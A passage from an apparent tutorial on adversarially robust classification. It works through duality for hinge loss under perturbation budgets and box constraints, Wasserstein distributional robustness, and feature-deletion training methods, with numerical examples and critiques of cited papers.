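Without a box, the hinge loss of each example is a convex function of its share of the budget. If the margin is above 1, the loss is flat at first and then rises at the constant rate ‖w‖∗; otherwise it rises at that rate from the start. The total loss is therefore also convex, so over shares that add up to Γ it is largest at a corner, where one example gets the whole budget. Any split among examples with margins of at most 1 attains the same maximum.

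The theorem holds for a family of allowed sets that Xu and colleagues define. The smallest lets the adversary alter only one example, by up to Γ, and the largest lets it divide Γ freely among the examples. These two sets and every set in between have the same worst case, including one that limits the sum of the square roots of Γ‖δ_i‖ to Γ.

Giving each example its own budget of Γ is much more pessimistic than sharing one budget, because the penalty can then be as large as NΓ‖w‖∗. For the two points with a budget of 1 each and no box, the worst losses are 2.6 and 3.5, for a total of 6.1, compared with 3.5 under a shared budget. Xu and colleagues call this a "box-type" set, meaning that the examples vary independently, not that each feature has a range.

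I'd be careful about reading the theorem as a guarantee against misclassification, though.

The worst-case attack may push an already misclassified example further to the wrong side, which raises the hinge loss without causing a new error.

The equivalence also gives a way to choose the regularisation coefficient. If the total noise in the data stays below c with probability 1 − η, the regularised value with coefficient c bounds the noisy training loss with at least that probability. If c is uncertain, the expected regularised value depends only on the mean of c, because the penalty is linear in c. Xu and colleagues also treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with a nearby training example of the same label, and Xu and colleagues use this to prove that regularised support vector machines generalise. Some kernels,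 including the widely used Gaussian kernel, replace the features with a richer set in which the data are always separable. The regularised value is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Adding the box

Now let every feature stay between 0 and 1. The first point has reaches (0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4) and the second has (0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4). The adversary can no longer use the whole budget on feature 1 of the second point, which can fall by only 0.5. With Γ = 1, some ways of dividing the budget give these losses:

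| Share of the first point | Share of the second point | Loss of the first | Loss of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The worst total loss is 3.1, and every split of the budget that gives the first example between 0.5 and 0.8 attains it. In these splits, the adversary uses the whole budget on feature 1 across both examples. Concentrating the budget on either example gives a smaller total.

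For the dual, the one-example derivation gives the term for each example:

max( 0, 1 − m_i + Σ_j r_ij max(|w_j| − λ, 0) ),

where r_ij is the reach of feature j in example i.

| λ | Budget term λΓ | First point | Second point | Bound on the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

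The best value is 3.25, at λ = 2.5. This improves on the norm-only value of 3.5 in the last row but is still 0.15 above the true value.

### Where the gap comes from

The first point has a margin above 1, so the first bit of budget used on it causes no loss. The loss then rises to 2.0 when feature 1 reaches zero, which takes 0.8 units of budget. A curve that is flat and then rises is not concave, and strong duality requires concavity here.

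The dual in effect replaces this curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. The envelope starts with a straight line of slope 2.5, from a loss of 0 at zero budget to a loss of 2.0 at a budget of 0.8. An adversary facing the envelopes would first allocate 0.5 units of budget to the second point, where each unit adds 3 to the loss, then the other 0.5 to the first point, where each unit adds 2.5. Adding the clean loss of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 3.25. On the actual curve, allocating 0.5 to the first point adds only 1.1, not 1.25.

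The gap does not grow with the number of examples. Suppose the adversary spends its budget on the steepest stretches of the envelopes first. When the budget runs out, at most one example is partway along a straight stretch. The envelope touches the true loss curve where each stretch ends, so only that example can contribute to the gap, and its envelope exceeds its true loss by at most m_i − 1. The dual value therefore overstates the total loss by at most the largest margin minus 1, which is 0.4 here. With N examples, the error in the average loss is at most this amount divided by N.

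Closing the gap exactly is NP-hard in general, because the knapsack problem with indivisible blocks is a special case. A block with whole-number cost c_i and value v_i corresponds to an example with two features. The movable feature has reach c_i and a large weight W, and the fixed feature sets the initial margin to 1 + Wc_i − v_i. Moving the first feature all the way gives a hinge loss of v_i, but stopping one unit short gives zero loss if W is at least as large as every v_i. With a whole-number budget, the adversary must therefore choose which blocks to take.

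If all clean margins are at most 1, every loss curve is concave and the dual is exact. The examples then pool their reaches. Writing R_j for the sum of r_ij over the examples, the rise in the total loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λΓ + Σ_j R_j max(|w_j| − λ, 0) ],

which is the one-example penalty with larger reaches. This also shows when the box makes no difference. If the feature with the largest weight has a pooled reach of at least Γ among examples with margins of at most 1, the adversary can spend everything at the top rate, and plain norm regularisation gives the exact worst case. A thousand such examples with an average reach of 0.5 can absorb a budget of 500. In the two-point example, only the second point counts, and its reach of 0.5 is less than Γ = 1.

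### From examples to distributions

The gap disappears if the adversary can move part of an example. This is natural when each example stands for a share of a population, though it seems artificial for a single record. Suppose the data set has eight copies of each point and Γ = 8. The adversary can move five copies of the first point by 0.8 and all eight copies of the second by 0.5, which uses the whole budget. Each altered copy has a loss of 2.0, so the total is 26, or 3.25 per pair of points.

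Wasserstein distributional robustness makes this precise. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one into the other. The adversary can choose any distribution within distance ε = Γ/N of the data. We can keep the labels fixed by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. Many other measures of the difference between distributions don't suit this purpose. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, lets the adversary reweight the training examples but not move them.

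Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive the dual in three steps.

First, they describe the altered distribution by where the probability of each example goes. Let Q_i be the distribution of the places to which example i moves. The adversary's problem is to

maximise (1/N) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[loss(x)] subject to (1/N) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[‖x − x_i‖] ≤ ε,

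where E_{Q_i} is the average over Q_i. Second, they attach a multiplier λ to the budget. The objective and the constraint are both linear in the Q_i, however strangely the loss depends on x, and under mild conditions strong duality holds. Third, for a fixed λ, each Q_i should put all its probability where loss(x) − λ‖x − x_i‖ is largest. This leaves

minimise over λ ≥ 0: λε + (1/N) Σ_i max over x of [ loss(x) − λ‖x − x_i‖ ].

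Apart from the division by N, this is the dual for whole examples. The dual value of 3.25, or 1.625 per example, is therefore exact for a slightly different problem, in which the adversary can move part of a point's weight. One distribution that attains this value moves 0.625 of the first point's weight by 0.8, leaves the rest in place, and moves all of the second point by 0.5. The total weighted movement is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1, and the total loss is 0.625 × 2.0 + 2.0 = 3.25.

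It is a little surprising that the worst-case loss is tractable, since even computing the distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points is intractable in high dimensions (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The worst-case loss avoids this difficulty because some worst-case distribution, or a sequence of distributions approaching the worst case, needs only a few points per example. For the hinge loss, which has two linear pieces, two points per example are enough.

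The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues also gives lower and upper bounds on the worst-case average. The lower bound comes from moving only whole examples. The upper bound is the clean average plus ε times the loss function's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change. In the example, these bounds are 1.55 and 1.75, half the totals of 3.1 and 3.5 found above. For a fixed list of records, 1.55 is the true worst case and 1.625 is a close upper bound. If the records are a sample from a population, 1.625 is the right worst case around the observed data.

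Without a box, non-separability is no longer necessary. If the first point is again the only example and the budget is 0.1, moving the whole point causes no hinge loss. But the adversary can move a fraction 1/k of its weight by a distance of 0.1k, for a loss of 0.3 − 0.4/k. As k grows, this approaches the regularised value of 0.3 without reaching it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a similar one-dimensional example, in which no worst distribution exists because a vanishing amount of probability escapes to infinity. They prove that a worst distribution always exists if the range of inputs is closed and bounded, as it is in a box.

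The radius ε can account for sampling error instead of an attacker. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to choose it so that the ball contains the true distribution with a given probability, provided that extreme values are rare enough. In high dimensions, the required radius shrinks very slowly as examples are added. With 57 features, halving the radius under their formula takes 2⁵⁷ times as many examples once the sample is large enough. In practice, they recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation.

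### Extra multipliers for a bounded range

Suppose the valid inputs are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cx ≤ d. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn the inner maximum over x into linear constraints by giving each example a multiplier for every inequality. For the hinge loss, the result is to

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ_i s_i

subject to, for every example i,

1 − m_i + μ_i·(d − Cx_i) ≤ s_i, ‖Cᵀμ_i + y_i w‖∗ ≤ λ, μ_i ≥ 0 and s_i ≥ 0.

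Here s_i is the example's term in the dual, and d − Cx_i gives the slack in each inequality. The second constraint requires the multipliers to cancel enough of the weights that the remainder is no larger than λ. The penalty for cancelling is larger when the input has more slack.

A box gives each feature one inequality for its upper limit and one for its lower limit. At λ = 2.5 in the running example, only feature 1's weight is too large, by 0.5, so its lower limit gets a multiplier of 0.5 in both examples. The room to that limit is 0.8 in the first example and 0.5 in the second, so the multiplier adds 0.4 and 0.25 to the left side of the first constraint. The smallest possible s_i are then 0 and 0.75, and the objective is 2.5 × 0.5 + 0.75/2 = 1.625.

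If the inputs have no limits, the μ_i vanish and the second constraint becomes ‖w‖∗ ≤ λ. The optimal λ is then ‖w‖∗, so the problem reduces to the regularised support vector machine.

When the budget measures the sum of absolute changes, all of these constraints are linear in the weights, so a learner can choose w, b and the multipliers together in one linear program. This program can be large: the Spambase data described earlier would need about 525,000 box multipliers, two for each feature of each e-mail. For a simple box, we can eliminate them with the formula for the reaches, but the general form also allows linear dependencies between features. The examples interact only through λ and the weights, which helps algorithms that divide the work among processors.

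### When the penalty depends on the data

A regulariser depends only on the weights. With a box, the penalty also depends on the reaches, so the same weights can have different penalties on different data sets, and no norm can reproduce this. The equivalence holds only where the box has no effect, such as when the pooled reach is large.

Categorical features break the equivalence even when the numeric features have no limits. *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (2022) proves this with one numeric feature, one binary feature and a radius below 1. We can see the reason by working out the dual for a single example. Let β be the weight of the numeric feature, let ℓ₀ be the clean logistic loss, and let ℓ₁ be the loss after switching the binary feature, which costs one unit of budget. The dual is to minimise

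λε + max(ℓ₀, ℓ₁ − λ) subject to λ ≥ |β|.

Since ε is less than 1, raising λ pays as long as ℓ₁ − λ is the larger term. The minimum is therefore

ℓ₀ + ε max(|β|, ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

Suppose β = 0.5 and the weights are fixed, so that switching the binary feature always lowers the margin by 2. If the clean margin is 1, the loss rises by 1.0, so the penalty is 1.0ε. If the clean margin is 4, the loss rises by only 0.11 and the penalty is 0.5ε.

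The proof in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* uses the fact that, as the numeric feature of an example varies, the robust objective has a kink where the two terms in the maximum cross, while the objective of any regularised logistic regression is smooth. Without the binary feature, the kink disappears and the usual norm penalty returns. *It's All in the Mix* (2023), which covers both classification and regression, compares two data sets that differ only in the continuous features of one example and on which a regulariser has the same value.

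### Training with a fixed multiplier

For a neural network, even the inner maximum over x for a given λ is hard to compute. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) makes this manageable by fixing λ in advance instead of setting the budget. For each training example, its algorithm searches for the input that maximises the loss minus λ times the squared Euclidean distance from the example, then updates the network's weights using the loss at that input.

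This works well if the loss is smooth and λ is large. The squared distance then curves more strongly than the loss, so their difference has a single peak and a few steps of gradient ascent come close to it. The procedure determines the budget, which is the average squared distance that the examples moved. The dual value for the training data equals the true worst case at that budget and is an upper bound at any other.

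The two-point example, which measures distance by the sum of absolute changes, shows why the choice of distance matters. With λ slightly above 2.5, only the second point moves, by 0.5. With λ slightly below 2.5, the first point also moves, by 0.8, so the total change jumps to 1.3. Without splitting an example, no λ uses a budget of exactly 1. The dual is exact at budgets of 0.5 and 1.3, where the worst-case total losses are 2.0 and 4.0, but leaves a gap for budgets in between. With a smooth loss and a large enough multiplier on the squared distance, the best perturbation changes continuously with λ, so these jumps do not occur.

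Sinha and colleagues also bounded the worst-case loss on new data by adding an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. They acknowledged that this term may be too large for security-critical uses and left it out of their plots. Applying the dual directly to a labelled test set avoids the error term, but the guarantee then covers only those examples.

Training with this method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every method compared reached at least 99% accuracy without an attack. This method made the fewest errors under small attacks, even when the attacks used the max-norm. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples. Large budgets require a small λ, which removes the guarantee, and the method did worse than its competitors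 at those budgets. It also offers no guarantee for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, because such networks are not smooth.

### Distributional certificates for networks

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, address ReLU networks directly. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. In a region, a matrix J gives the rates at which the class scores change with the inputs. Their October 2025 paper bounds the worst-case average loss from both sides:

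clean average + lε ≤ worst case ≤ clean average + Lε.

The upper slope L is a constant times the largest norm of J over all regions. The lower slope l is the fastest rate at which a wrong class can gain on the right one along a direction that stays in one region forever. The proof of the lower bound moves a tiny fraction of one example's probability very far in that direction, as in the example where probability escapes to infinity. A box prevents this, so the lower bound does not apply to images with pixels between 0 and 1. The upper bound remains valid with a box, but it does not account for any protection the box provides.

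However, the constant in L is wrong for the budget used in most of this text. For a budget in the r-norm, whose dual norm has exponent s, the paper gives the constant as 2^(1/s). It should be 2^(1/r), the largest possible r-norm of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores. The two values agree for the Euclidean norm. For the max-norm, the paper's constant is twice as large as necessary, which is safe. For the sum of absolute changes, the paper's constant is 1 when it should be 2.

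We can check this on the running example by treating the classifier as a two-class network whose class scores are half the classifier's score and its negative, which makes the cross-entropy loss equal to the logistic loss. The largest entry of J is 1.5, so the paper's formula gives L = 1.5. But without a box, lowering feature 1 eventually raises the loss by 3 per unit, so L is too low by a factor of two to be an upper bound.

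The paper's lower bound for smooth networks also fails in general. It uses the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, but the adversary may have to move the input a long way through a nearly flat region to reach that slope. For example, suppose a network with one input x gives the right class a score of 0 and the wrong class a score of 10/(1 + e^(−x)). The steepest slope of the difference is 2.5. But starting from x = −10, no move raises the loss by more than about 0.68 per unit of distance, so the worst-case loss rises at a rate of at most about 0.68.

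Le and colleagues show the bounds only for a toy network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Their larger experiments measure accuracy under attack, which gives no guarantee. The attack leaves half the weight of each image in place and moves the other half by up to twice the budget, so the average change stays within it. The table gives some results for a max-norm budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks that alter every image within the budget. The last column follows from the others because mixed accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the clean and altered halves.

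| Data and network | Clean | AutoAttack | Their attack, every image moved | Their attack, half moved | Altered half alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 74.05% | 65.25% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, RN-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 56.30% | 54.65% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 72.58% | 38.77% | 39.12% | 43.61% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, RN-18 | 65.45% | 27.67% | 28.26% | 37.64% | 9.8% |

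On CIFAR-10, moving half the weight twice the standard distance lowers accuracy more than moving all of it the standard distance. The standard distance lowers the first network's accuracy by about 20 points, and twice that distance lowers it by 57, more than double. Like the first point of the running example, many images need a substantial push before the attack has any effect. On CIFAR-100, the standard distance lowers the third network's accuracy by 33 points and twice that distance lowers it by 58, less than double, so spreading the budget evenly is the better attack.

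Le and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations underestimate how vulnerable networks are. The lower CIFAR-10 figures don't support this for an attacker who must keep every image within 8/255, because the attack changes half of the images by up to 16/255. Under the same limit as AutoAttack, their attack is slightly weaker on all four networks. Their figures show that a certificate for one kind of budget guarantees little under the other, because a limit on the average change permits large changes to some images.

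## Training a linear classifier with the penalty

The penalty formulas hold for fixed weights, but training has to choose the weights, so it is a minimisation with the adversary's maximisation inside it. If we replace the inner maximisation with its dual, which is a minimisation, the two merge into one problem over weights and multipliers.

### The single-level program

Suppose there are N examples with n features each, and each example has its own budget B. The reach of a feature depends on the sign of its weight, which we don't know before training, so the program needs the room on both sides. Let D_ij be the distance from x_ij down to its lower limit and U_ij the distance up to its upper limit, with multipliers μ_ij and ν_ij. For the hinge loss, the training problem is to

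minimise (c/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every example i and feature j,

ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + Bλ_i + Σ_j (D_ij μ_ij + U_ij ν_ij),

λ_i + μ_ij ≥ y_i w_j,

λ_i + ν_ij ≥ −y_i w_j,

with ξ_i, λ_i, μ_ij and ν_ij non-negative.

The constant c sets the strength of an ordinary regularisation term, and ξ_i is an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss of example i. Multipliers larger than necessary only raise ξ_i, so minimising the objective favours a tight bound. In the running example with B = 1, setting λ = 2, μ_1 = 1 and all other multipliers to zero gives ξ = 1 − 1.4 + 2 + 0.8 = 2.4, the exact worst-case loss.

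The program has 2Nn + 2N + n + 1 variables and 2Nn + N inequalities, not counting the sign conditions. For Spambase, with N = 4,601 e-mails and n = 57 features, this gives 533,774 variables and 529,115 inequalities. A support vector machine without an adversary needs only 4,659 variables. But all but 4,601 of the inequalities involve three variables each, and solvers can exploit this.

The problem stays convex in w and b because the hinge loss is convex in them for any fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The min-max form is still awkward for a solver because it contains products of weights and perturbations. In the dual program, the only products of unknowns are in the squared norm.

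In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) contrast this with feature selection, where the learner keeps the K most helpful features of each example instead of guarding against their loss. The inner maximum then becomes a minimum, and a minimum of convex functions is generally not convex, so training is harder than in the worst-case problem.

### Three ways to solve it

The most direct approach is to give the whole program to a standard solver. This produces an accurate solution along with all the multipliers, and it is easy to add other linear constraints. But it scales poorly, because each step of a general interior-point method can need memory quadratic and time cubic in Nn, as Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis note in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008).

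Subgradient descent avoids storing the multipliers. At the current weights, the greedy algorithm finds a worst perturbation δ_i for each example. If the resulting loss is positive, −y_i(x_i + δ_i) is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. This is because the loss with δ_i held fixed never exceeds the worst-case loss and equals it at the current weights, so the tangent to the fixed-perturbation loss at those weights also lies below the worst-case loss.

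In the running example with B = 1, the altered input is (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). A step of size 0.1, ignoring the regularisation term, changes the weights from (3, −2, 1, 0.5) to (3, −1.95, 1.09, 0.54) and the bias from −1.5 to −1.4. The worst-case loss falls from 2.4 to about 2.18. In ordinary training, this example would not have contributed to the update, because its clean hinge loss is zero. The robust step doesn't change the weight of feature 1, because the adversary has set that feature to zero.

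Each pass takes little more computation than a pass of ordinary training, but subgradient methods converge slowly. Their error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many steps. They also have no natural stopping point.

Constraint generation lies between the two. A robust constraint is equivalent to a long list of ordinary ones, one for each corner of the allowed set. Most of these don't affect the solution, so the solver starts with few or none and adds violated constraints as the greedy algorithm finds them. The *Dataset Shift* chapter uses a bundle method, which combines the worst perturbations of all the examples into one new constraint per round. After t rounds, the quadratic program has only t such constraints.

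The optimal value of this small program is a lower bound on the best possible objective, and the true objective at the current weights is an upper bound. Training can stop when the two bounds are close enough. Reaching a gap of ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε rounds, and in practice the method needed at most a few hundred. Memory and time per round grow linearly with the size of the data.

I'd use the full program for data sets with up to perhaps a few hundred thousand feature values, or when the allowed set has extra linear constraints that the greedy algorithm can't handle. Constraint generation suits larger data sets when the accuracy of the result must be known. Subgradient steps make sense when the data arrive in a stream or don't fit in memory, and when a moderately accurate classifier is good enough.

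### Deleting up to K features

Globerson and Roweis consider an adversary that can set up to K features of each example to zero. They had in mind words that disappear from spam and camera pixels that stop working. Deleting feature j lowers the margin by y_i w_j x_ij, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest products. The dual of its problem is to

minimise K z_i + Σ_j v_ij subject to z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i w_j x_ij and v_ij ≥ 0.

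Here z_i is the multiplier on the deletion budget. Each feature needs only one multiplier of its own, because deletion moves it in only one direction. Replacing the penalty in the hinge loss with the dual value gives a quadratic program with about Nn variables.

Their text allows up to K deletions, but their program requires exactly K. In the running example, the products are 2.4, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Deleting the three features with positive products lowers the margin by 3.5, but deleting all four lowers it by only 2.9, so the program understates the worst case when K = 4. Adding the condition z_i ≥ 0 fixes this. It also means that words that don't occur in an e-mail need no multiplier, which makes the program much smaller for text.

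Globerson and Roweis tested the robust classifier on 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are hard for an ordinary support vector machine to tell apart, with only 50 training images per digit. They deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images and averaged the results over 20 random samples of the data. As they deleted more pixels, the robust classifier's error grew more slowly than the support vector machine's. Because the deletions were random, the test measures resistance to failing pixels, not to an attacker. This also explains why the best K was well below the number of deleted pixels. For example, the best K was 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing.

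On Spambase, again with 50 training examples, the robust classifier had a lower error even when no words were missing. The *Dataset Shift* chapter repeats the comparison on a larger problem, with 4,000 training e-mails from one inbox, 7,500 test e-mails from three different inboxes, and 206,908 words. The full dual program would have about 828 million box multipliers, so the chapter uses the bundle method. The robust classifier correctly classified 86.63% of the test e-mails, against 77.20% for the support vector machine. No words had been deleted, so the gain came from coping with ordinary differences between inboxes. I find this more persuasive than a test with artificial deletions. The chapter chose K = 14 using a separate set of e-mails. Including K = 0 among the candidates lets the learner fall back on an ordinary support vector machine when robustness doesn't help.

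A variant that deletes the same K features from every example is less pessimistic but much harder to solve. It is still convex in w, but the adversary must maximise a sum of hinge losses over one shared set of deletions, and the greedy choice no longer works. Trying every set of 10 features out of 57 would require checking about 43 billion sets.

### From exponentially many constraints to a small program

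Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give each feature j a cost a_j, which reflects its importance, and let the adversary delete features with a total cost of at most B. Let V be the total cost of all the features and P = V − B the least that can survive. Their starting program has a constraint for every example i and every set J of surviving features:

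y_i(b + Σ_{j in J} w_j x_ij) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i,

where V(J) is the cost of the survivors. The program minimises the average ξ_i while keeping every weight between −C and C. The required margin is 1 after the heaviest possible deletion and larger after a lighter one. With four features of cost 1 and B = 1, it is 1 when three features survive and 4/3 when all four do.

This program is exponentially large. With 57 features of cost 1 and a budget of 5, each example has over four million possible sets of exactly five deletions. Dekel and colleagues allow features to be partially deleted, which turns the search for the most violated constraint into a linear program, and then replace that linear program with its dual. The resulting training program has on the order of Nn variables and constraints.

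They prove that the small program's solution always satisfies every constraint of the large one, so the reported loss is never too low. They also prove that the two programs have the same optimal value if all costs are 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, and that otherwise, for suitably scaled inputs, the optimal values differ by at most C.

The last bound holds because, as in the knapsack problem, some worst-case deletion removes at most one feature partially. Rounding that feature changes the example's loss by at most its contribution to the margin, which is at most C. The bound is useful when the classifier relies on many small weights. If C is large enough for one feature alone to supply a margin of 1, the bound is of little use, since a classifier with zero weights and zero bias has a loss of only V/P.

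Dekel and colleagues also wrote their own interior-point solver. For Spambase, their formulation has 271,517 variables and 538,431 inequalities, but only about one entry in 110,000 of the constraint matrix is non-zero. Each example's multipliers interact with those of other examples only through the weights and bias, so the solver can eliminate the multipliers one example at a time, leaving a system with n + 1 unknowns.

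Simple elimination takes time proportional to Nn³ and memory proportional to Nn². The multipliers within each example interact only through λ_i and ξ_i, and also exploiting this reduces the time to Nn² and the memory to Nn. The number of steps hardly grows with the size of the problem and rarely exceeds 100. Training on the MNIST digits still needed a server with 16 GB of memory.

Their alternative is a version of the perceptron, a simple algorithm that updates its weights after each example. At each step, it computes the worst deletion, updates the weights using only the surviving features, and clips every weight to the range from −C to C. It then averages the weights over all steps. It needs only constant memory. In the experiments, it did slightly worse than the linear program against deletion and better when noise replaced the chosen features.

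#### How well the guarantee carries over to new data

The training program controls the loss on the training examples only. Dekel and colleagues bound the error on new examples under attack, assuming that the features lie between −1 and 1, all costs are positive and the bias is zero. Let ℓ be the fraction of training examples on which some allowed deletion pushes the margin below κV(J)/P, for a chosen κ > 0. With probability at least 1 − η, the error rate under attack is at most

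ℓ + √(2ℓβ/(N − 1)) + 2β/(N − 1), where β = ln(N/η) + Σ_j ln max(4PC/(κa_j), 1).

For 4,601 examples, 57 features of cost 1, B = 10, C = 0.1, κ = 1 and η = 0.05, β is about 179. If ℓ is 10%, the bound on the error rate is about 27%, which is loose but still informative. This is unusual for bounds of this type. Because β grows in proportion to the number of features, image data need many more examples.

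In another theorem, the adversary chooses B features of cost 1, and random noise between −1 and 1 with mean zero replaces them. If the margin on the surviving features is at least C√(2B ln(1/ε)), the noise changes the prediction with probability at most ε. With C = 0.1, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required margin is 0.96. The noise partly cancels, so its effect grows only with the square root of B, while the margin from redundant features can grow in proportion to their number.

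#### What the experiments measured

In one experiment, the data had 20 ordinary features and two extra features that were exact copies of the recorded label, and 20% of the labels were wrong. A support vector machine trained without the penalty relied almost entirely on the copies. It made no errors when one copy was missing, but its error rate rose to 47.7% when both were. The robust classifier, with a cost of 10 for each copy and a budget of 20, had an error rate of 22%, close to the roughly 20% that the label noise makes unavoidable.

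On real data, Dekel and colleagues either deleted the most damaging features within the budget or replaced them with noise. Their methods beat the support vector machine in every experiment except the one that used noise on a small breast cancer data set. They matched Globerson and Roweis's method on that data set and on Spambase, and clearly beat it on two sets of handwritten digits, where many pixels carry similar information.

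The comparison on digits somewhat favours them, because they set each pixel's cost by how much information it gives about the label and the adversary in the tests faced those same costs. Globerson and Roweis's method treats all features alike. When every pixel on MNIST had the same cost, even a small budget let the adversary severely degrade every classifier's performance.

### What the penalty does to the weights

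Ordinary regularisation penalises all weights. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, and the lasso adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights. The adversarial penalty applies only to weights that the adversary can exploit. The table shows how much each term rises, per unit, when the size of one weight in the running example increases slightly. It uses half the sum of squares as the ridge term and sets B = 1.

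| Weight | Size | Ridge | Lasso | Budget only | Box only | Box and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| w_2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| w_3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| w_4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last column, each rate is the distance the adversary moves the feature. Weights smaller than λ = 2 add nothing to the penalty, and larger ones increase it at a rate of up to the feature's full reach. The budget therefore works as a soft cap on how much the classifier relies on any one feature. The learner can reduce the penalty by shifting weight from feature 1 to feature 3 until feature 3 becomes worth attacking too.

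The dual of Globerson and Roweis's training problem shows the same effect. As in an ordinary support vector machine, the weight vector is a combination of training examples, but here the adversary has removed a total of K features from each example. A feature that the adversary always removes contributes nothing to the combination, so its weight can't stay large. At the solution, removing any one of several features would often increase the loss equally, and the adversary removes a fraction of each.

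With a box and no budget, the penalty is a multiple of the lasso term if every feature can move by the same amount, so training instead tends to set many weights to zero. Dekel and colleagues warn that such sparse classifiers are more vulnerable to deletion. Whether many small weights or a few large ones are more robust therefore depends on the adversary.

Another difference is that the penalty is inside the loss. With the hinge loss, an example whose worst-case margin is above 1 adds nothing, however large its penalty. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* studies the extreme case, in which the learner minimises ‖w‖ while keeping every example's margin at least 1 under any max-norm perturbation of size ε. The examples whose worst-case margin is exactly 1 are the adversarial support vectors. The solution is a combination of their perturbed versions, and removing the other examples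 would not change it.

### Linked examples

Linked objects, such as web pages, often have the same label (spam or legitimate), so a classifier can do better by labelling them together. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, train such a classifier against an adversary that can change up to D yes-or-no attributes across the whole network. Their model scores a labelling by adding up weights for each object's attributes and a bonus for each pair of linked objects with the same label. Training requires the true labelling to outscore every other labelling by at least the number of labels in which they differ.

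The inner problem now optimizes over altered attributes and wrong labellings at once, and its objective contains products of an attribute and a label. Torkamani and Lowd replace each product with a new variable that can't exceed either factor, which makes the inner problem a linear program. They then take its dual, which turns the training problem into a single quadratic program whose number of constraints grows linearly with the numbers of objects and links.

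Torkamani (2013), in a longer report with the same title, gives a theorem that is false as stated. According to the theorem, the linear program always has a whole-number solution when there are two classes and the weights are non-negative, so the learned weights are exactly optimal. The proof attaches a multiplier to the budget constraint and shows that there is a whole-number solution for any fixed value of the multiplier, but this doesn't prove the theorem for a fixed budget.

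One counterexample is a single object with no links and two attributes, both present, each adding 1 to the score of the correct label. The correct label leads by 2, and the required lead is 1. With D = 1, the adversary can remove one attribute and reduce the lead to 1, which is still enough, so the true shortfall is zero. The linear program allows removing half of each attribute and switching half of the label, which gives a shortfall of 0.5.

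The same gap appeared when examples with a hinge loss shared a budget. It arises because a small change may have no effect until a further change flips the label. The program still gives a valid upper bound, so training with it is safe but sometimes too conservative.

The experiments used artificial networks, political blogs and Reuters news articles. The number of attributes the attacker could change was at most 25% of the number present in the data. Torkamani compared the method with three special cases of it: one that ignored the adversary, one that ignored the links, and an ordinary support vector machine that ignored both. The full method had the lowest error at almost every strength of attack. Tuning it for a 20% attack raised its error on unaltered data by less than one percentage point for the artificial networks and Reuters articles, and slightly lowered it for the blogs, whose vocabulary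 had changed between training and testing.

The classifier that used links without expecting an adversary could do worse than the plain support vector machine, because the links spread mistakes to neighbouring objects once enough objects had the wrong label. Random changes of the same size hardly affected any method. The attack in these tests solves the same linear program that the method trains against. Finding the attack that causes the most errors is generally NP-hard, so stronger attacks may exist.

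The adversary in this model can't add or remove links, although spammers do. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) allow these changes. They relax the attacker's problem, use duality to get a convex quadratic upper bound, and prove a limit on how far the resulting solution can be from the best one.

### Faster training without a box

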